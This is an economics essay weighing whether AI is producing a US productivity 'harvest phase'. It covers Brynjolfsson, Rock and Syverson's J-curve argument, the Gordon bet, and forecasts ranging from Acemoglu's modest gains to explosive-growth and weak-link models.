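In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that "we are now transitioning out of this investment phase into a harvest phase" (quoted in Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Statisticians had just cut their estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters' running estimates put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7%. Strong output growth with fewer added jobs implies faster productivity growth, which he estimated at about 2.7% for the year, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He added that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm the trend. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* points out that he also has a commercial interest in the question because he co-founded an AI consulting firm.

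Official figures put productivity growth at 2.1% in 2025, below Brynjolfsson's 2.7% and well below the 3.0% of 2024. The lower job count raised measured productivity, but output grew less than expected. The first estimate of business output growth in the fourth quarter was an annual rate of 2.6%, and a later estimate was 1.3%. Brynjolfsson's figure is closer to productivity growth between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025, which the bureau first put at 2.8% and then at 2.5%.

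An ordinary upswing could produce similar numbers. When demand grows faster than firms hire, existing workers and machines do more, and productivity rises until hiring catches up. In 2025 output rose by 2.6% and hours by 0.4%, which fits this explanation as well as it fits AI. But productivity has grown at its faster pace since mid-2022, which is a long time for firms to put off hiring.

Another explanation is that the workforce became more experienced. More experienced workers produce more per hour, and this added 0.4 points in 2025 that did not come directly from better technology. AI may have contributed indirectly, since Brynjolfsson's own research found that it was hurting entry-level workers most, and a workforce with fewer beginners is more experienced on average.

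Syverson is more cautious than his co-author. In a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), an American think tank, he argued that AI was unlikely to have started the acceleration by itself. AI investment was still small in 2022, while job-switching and business formation had risen during the pandemic. AI could have begun to contribute later.

He also checked whether the industries that use AI most had improved most. For each sector, he compared the change in its contribution to productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with the share of firms using AI in 2025. The relationship was positive but too weak to rule out chance. Retail weakened it considerably, because productivity there accelerated despite little use of AI. Without retail the correlation more than doubled, but Syverson warned against dropping a sector just because it doesn't fit the pattern.

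*Firm Data on AI*, a working paper from early 2026 by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, reported that about 90% of the firms surveyed saw no effect of AI on their productivity. That is what one would expect while firms are still investing. Any national productivity gain from AI would then have to come from a small minority of firms, which is possible if they are large. Brynjolfsson describes "a small cohort of power users" who are automating whole processes while many businesses make little use of AI.

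Rock has suggested a way to reconcile these findings. He told the writer Andrew McAfee that the gains now visible probably come from the machine learning of the 2010s, while generative AI is too young to affect national statistics. McAfee, who co-founded a consulting firm with Rock and Brynjolfsson, reports the conversation in geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here*. If Rock is right, the earlier machine learning is in its harvest phase while generative AI is entering its dip. But almost any path of productivity would fit two overlapping J-curves of unknown size.

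### The bet with Robert Gordon

Brynjolfsson has a $400 bet with Robert Gordon, the economist who regarded the fast growth of 1995 to 2004 as a one-off. Brynjolfsson wins if labour productivity in private business outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon pointed out that it had grown by only 1.1% a year in the 2010s. In Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), Brynjolfsson calls the wager "more of a reputational bet".

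He is ahead. Productivity growth averaged 2.2% a year through the third quarter of 2026, so he needs only about 1% a year from then on. In August 2026, 14 forecasters gave him a 66% chance of winning on the forecasting site Metaculus, under the question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*.

Brynjolfsson's lead in the bet comes largely from a jump in productivity early in the pandemic, in 2020. From 2021 to 2025, productivity growth in the sector the bet covers averaged only about 1.6% a year, according to FRED, too little to win the bet. Syverson thinks the pandemic swings mostly reflected changes in who was working and how fully firms used their capacity. The bet's terms also don't mention AI, so Brynjolfsson could win without being right about the cause.

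### Telling a harvest from an upswing

The J-curve theory allows for both fast and slow productivity growth, so the growth rate alone can't confirm or refute it. Other patterns would be more informative.

| Evidence | Harvest phase | Ordinary upswing |
|---|---|---|
| Where productivity rises most | Firms that invested heavily in training and reorganisation some years before | Firms whose sales have grown fastest |
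| Source of the gain | TFP, even after adjusting for how intensively firms use workers and machines | Mainly more intensive use of workers and machines |
| Uncounted investment | Slows after an earlier surge | No particular pattern |
| Duration | Many years | Until hiring catches up |

Syverson's comparison of sectors comes closest to the first test, but it uses AI adoption in 2025, whereas the theory requires a measure of investment made years earlier. Data like the Belgian transactions would allow a better version and would also help with the third test. Brynjolfsson's claim looks doubtful on that test, because firms are adopting AI faster than before, and if their spending on training and reorganisation is accelerating too, the United States should still be in the investment phase.

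Official figures tend to understate productivity growth in the investment phase and overstate it in the harvest phase. In 2025 measured TFP grew by 0.8% and capital by 2.7%. Suppose uncounted investment is 5% of total output. If it rose by 15% that year, true TFP growth was about 1.4% by the authors' formula. If it did not rise, as might happen in a harvest phase, true growth was about 0.6%. So if Brynjolfsson is right that the harvest has begun, productivity is improving more slowly than the official figures suggest.

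## What do the two papers imply for forecasts of transformative AI?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some forecasters define it by its effects. Davidson (2021) reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that his colleague Ajeya Cotra used the term for AI that makes the world economy grow by about 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. Others define it by what it can do. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, describe systems that match or exceed people at virtually all cognitive work.

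Implementation lags delay AI's economic effects but not its capabilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI matches people at nearly all cognitive work in 2035 and firms need another 15 years to reorganise around it. A forecaster who defines transformative AI by capabilities should answer 2035, and one who defines it by economic growth should answer 2050, even if they agree about everything that will happen. But AI companies pay for some of their research out of sales, so slow adoption could slow the technology too, unless investors are willing to wait.

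AI may cause harm before firms have reorganised to use it, since an attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce. The Stanford growth economist Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that "weak links", the steps in a process that AI can't yet do, slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because a production process needs every link to work while an attacker needs to break only one. His example is someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. GDP could look normal until the day of the attack, so anyone forecasting danger should look directly at what AI can do.

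### What flat statistics can tell a forecaster

If important technologies take decades to raise productivity, a few years of flat productivity growth are weak evidence against a large later effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the lag is longer when the restructuring is more far-reaching, so the most transformative technology might take the longest to raise productivity.

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster thinks it equally likely that AI will eventually raise productivity growth a lot or never raise it noticeably. If it never does, growth is certain to stay flat. If AI will eventually have a large effect, growth has probability p of still being flat after a given time. If growth is still flat then, the probability of a large effect is p/(1 + p) by Bayes' rule. This probability falls the longer growth stays flat, because p falls.

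| Years of flat growth | Chance of this if the effect will be large (p) | Updated probability of a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 47% |
| 10 | 60% | 38% |
| 20 | 20% | 17% |
| 30 | 5% | 5% |

Five flat years barely lower the probability of transformative AI, but thirty nearly rule it out. The result depends on the lag the forecaster expects and the date they count from. Someone who expects a lag like the thirty years it took electric factories to spread might put p at 90% after ten years, which would still leave the probability of transformative AI at 47%. AI has had four years to raise productivity if the count starts with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but fourteen if it starts with the 2012 breakthroughs in image recognition. A forecaster who chooses the lag and starting date after seeing the data can explain away any number of flat years.

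Flat productivity growth is not evidence that AI will have a large effect, because it is always at least as likely if AI won't. A dip in productivity is little better as evidence, because firms that spend heavily on reorganising will produce a dip whether or not the reorganisation eventually succeeds.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson offer a test that AI could fail. They write that a technology does not qualify as a general purpose technology at a given time if investment in it generates no economically significant intangible assets. So if firms spent heavily on AI for years and investors valued that spending at no more than its cost, the argument for a long lag would have no basis.

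The test guards against calling any fashionable invention a general purpose technology, but it is easier to pass than it should be. It relies on share prices, so a technology could pass during a bubble, or because investors put a high value on a reorganisation that may later fail. The words "at that time" also allow a forecaster to say that the intangibles will come later, so a forecast still needs a deadline.

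### From a tenth of a point to 30% a year

The precedents in the two papers suggest that AI will raise productivity modestly. Past accelerations added roughly one or two percentage points a year to productivity growth for about a decade. One extra point a year for ten years would leave output per hour 10% higher than otherwise, and two would leave it 22% higher. That would matter a great deal for governments and wages, but it would fall far short of a second industrial revolution.

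Over longer periods, even these accelerations disappear into the trend. According to Conversable Economist's summary of Jones's work, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but growth has not risen above its old average. Without all of those inventions, growth might have fallen below 2%.

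Daron Acemoglu's estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is lower than the precedents. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over by the average cost saving, much as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did for drivers and call centres. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports his result, less than 0.1 points a year of extra TFP growth over a decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points. Defensible choices of inputs can therefore change the result by a factor of more than seven, so the method doesn't constrain a forecast very tightly. The result also depends on which tasks AI can do, and a list made in 2024 goes out of date quickly.

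At the other end of the range, some researchers argue that AI could cause explosive growth, usually defined as growth of the world economy above 30% a year. Davidson points out that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. He attributes this acceleration to a feedback loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI systems could do the work of people, including research, extra output could fund more AI systems and the loop would restart.

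Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, showed that explosive growth doesn't require feedback from research. In a simple model with no technological progress, growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs little enough to build. They guessed a cost of $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. At that cost, growing this fast would require the economy to invest about 20% of its output, which is ordinary for a Western country. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warned against placing much confidence in that figure.

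| | Effect on growth | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | under 0.1 points a year | under 1% higher than otherwise |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year | 7% higher |
| Past accelerations | 1 to 2 points a year | 10 to 22% higher |
| Explosive growth | 30% a year in total | about ten times what 3% growth would give |

### The weak-link reply

Jones and Tonetti give the most developed answer to the explosive-growth argument. In their model every task is essential, so unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. If AI performs tasks that account for a share s of GDP at no cost and without limit, output rises by a factor of

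(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and it is below 1 when tasks are hard to substitute. Software is about 2% of GDP, so with σ at 0.5, free and unlimited software would raise GDP by only 2%. If AI instead took over all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, GDP would rise by about 19% with their preferred σ of 0.3. With σ at 0.75, GDP would more than triple. These estimates are low because they leave out what the displaced workers would produce elsewhere.

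Brynjolfsson and colleagues had raised a related worry in a footnote. If people don't buy much more of what AI makes cheap, their spending shifts to industries where productivity grows slowly, and those industries count for more in average productivity growth.

In their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti assume that automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the date mainly marks when the model stops being usable.

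In the slower scenario, growth looks almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people always keep a few. Growth eventually explodes if machines take over everything, but falls to a low rate if people keep some tasks. If Jones and Tonetti are right, GDP is nearly useless for predicting which will happen.

Their historical estimates are shaky. They measured how quickly firms had automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, a step they call "heroic". Halving that rate cuts their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Critics object more to the scenarios. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come much sooner, so *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement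 to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

Forecasts of transformative AI depend as much on how quickly the gains arrive as on bottlenecks. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, making 95% of the economy's tasks free would multiply output by about 3.6. That would add less than three percentage points a year to growth if spread over fifty years, but about 14 if spread over ten. Weak links limit how far output can rise, but it could still rise very fast before reaching that limit. Implementation lags largely determine how many years the rise takes.

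### What the J-curve model leaves out

The J-curve model can't be used to predict whether AI will cause explosive growth or be just another general purpose technology, because it measures productivity growth without explaining it. The model has no mechanism for AI to speed up research or for extra output to buy more AI workers.

The model does help with a narrower question, whether explosive growth could be under way without appearing in GDP. The J-curve effect could keep a percentage point or two of growth out of GDP for several years, but it couldn't keep explosive growth out for long. Suppose total output stands at 100, of which 10 is uncounted investment, and grows by 30% while measured output grows by only 2%. Measured output rises from 90 to 91.8, so uncounted investment must rise from 10 to 38.2. After a second such year it would be 75, or 45% of total output. Firms could hardly move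 that much labour and equipment into reorganisation without a collapse in ordinary production.

### Does AI shorten its own lags?

The lags in the first paper come from electric motors and computers. Unlike those technologies, AI might be able to redesign a factory or an office itself. In the earlier example of a firm redesigning how it handles orders, much of the year's work consists of studying records, writing procedures and changing software. If AI could do most of that in a month, the firm would lose less output and see the gain sooner.

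Copying skills between machines could also save time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, citing the roboticist Gill Pratt, point out that once one machine has learned a skill, others can receive it over a network almost at once. A whole fleet of driverless cars can learn from a strange situation that only one of them has met, whereas a human workforce has to train each new member.

Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays lowered predicted growth only slightly, but the delay they modelled was the few years between investing in AI workers and having them. The lag in the two papers comes afterwards, while firms learn to use what they have bought. An AI that could take over an employee's job as it stands would avoid most of that lag, but one that could do only 80% of the job would not, because someone would still have to redesign the work around the other 20%.

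Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the speed at which people, organisations and institutions change limits how fast AI spreads, however quickly its abilities improve, and that people and organisations are most cautious where mistakes are dangerous. Conversable Economist likewise counts organisational and political change among the weak links. Waymo, for example, could copy its software to every car overnight, but still had to stop driverless freeway rides after California intervened. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that regulation could hold back explosive growth, but doubt that governments could sustain it, because that would probably require lasting cooperation between countries with strong reasons to defect.

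Recent evidence shows AI capabilities improving very fast. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone who expected in 2025 that AI's inability to finish whole jobs would be the lasting bottleneck should now give that view much less weight.

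But lags should be shortest for freelance projects. They come with a brief and a clear end, and the client doesn't have to reorganise anything to accept the result. At a success rate of 41%, though, the client still has to check which results are good.

There is much less sign of change inside firms. Most firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect on productivity, which suggests that wide access to capable AI had not produced widespread gains by then. The survey came before much of the recent improvement in AI, so it doesn't show how firms are responding to the latest models.

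New firms may be the quickest route to productivity gains from AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Titan Alon and co-authors, which found that firms more than five years old contribute little to overall productivity growth because gains at some cancel losses at others. A company that starts out with AI has no old routines to abandon, but it still has to win customers from established rivals, and that took online retailers two decades.

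AI will probably shorten the part of the lag that consists of office work, such as analysis, software and training. It will do less to speed up building things, getting permission and earning trust. A forecast that assumes the thirty-year lag of electrification is therefore likely to be too slow for software and professional services, but may be about right for hospitals or construction. The evidence isn't good enough to estimate the average lag across industries.

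### The authors' later views

Brynjolfsson now treats transformative AI as a serious near-term possibility. He, Ajay Agrawal and Anton Korinek write that the world is on the threshold of perhaps the most consequential economic transformation since the industrial revolution. They report that leading AI laboratories predict systems could match people at nearly all cognitive work within a decade, but note that such predictions are uncertain.

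*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine "Grand Challenges" for economists, including growth, safety risks, the distribution of income and decision-making power, and the dynamics of the transition. The lag argument is more urgent here than it was in 2017, when the gap between technology and institutions was mainly a reason for patience with disappointing statistics. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal write that "our institutions, organizations, skills, and economic models are struggling to keep pace" with AI, and they locate the greatest risks and opportunities of the coming decade in that gap.

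Rock and Syverson have been more reserved. Their comments on the recent productivity figures are about the present and imply little about whether or when transformative AI will arrive.

### What to watch before GDP moves

Firms' market values should move first, because they reflect expectations. The values of firms that use AI, such as banks and manufacturers, would be the most informative, since a chipmaker's shares can rise sharply when other companies buy chips, whether or not the chips turn out to be useful. If investors came to value AI spending at ordinary firms well above its cost, that would suggest these firms were building something lasting. But a bubble or growing market power would also raise share prices, as would lower interest rates, which make distant profits worth more today. Share prices also reflect only what shareholders expect to receive, so a technology that mainly benefits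 customers, or endangers everyone, could be transformative without making shares expensive.

Spending on reorganisation and training is closer to the mechanism in the two papers. A surge across many industries would suggest that firms were building the assets they need to use AI. But statistical agencies rarely record this spending. Invoices between firms, like those in the Belgian study, show what a firm pays consultants and trainers but not the hours its own staff put in. The indicator could also mislead in the scenario that matters most, because if AI makes reorganisation cheap, firms could change a great deal while spending less.

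AI revenue shows that customers are willing to pay, which is harder to fake than enthusiasm in a survey. It tends to move before productivity because firms pay for AI while they are still learning to use it. For the same reason, early revenue can come from experiments that firms later abandon. AI companies also sell to one another, so adding up their sales counts some money twice. Falling prices, on the other hand, make revenue understate growth in use. If the price of a task drops by 90% and firms buy five times as many, revenue halves.
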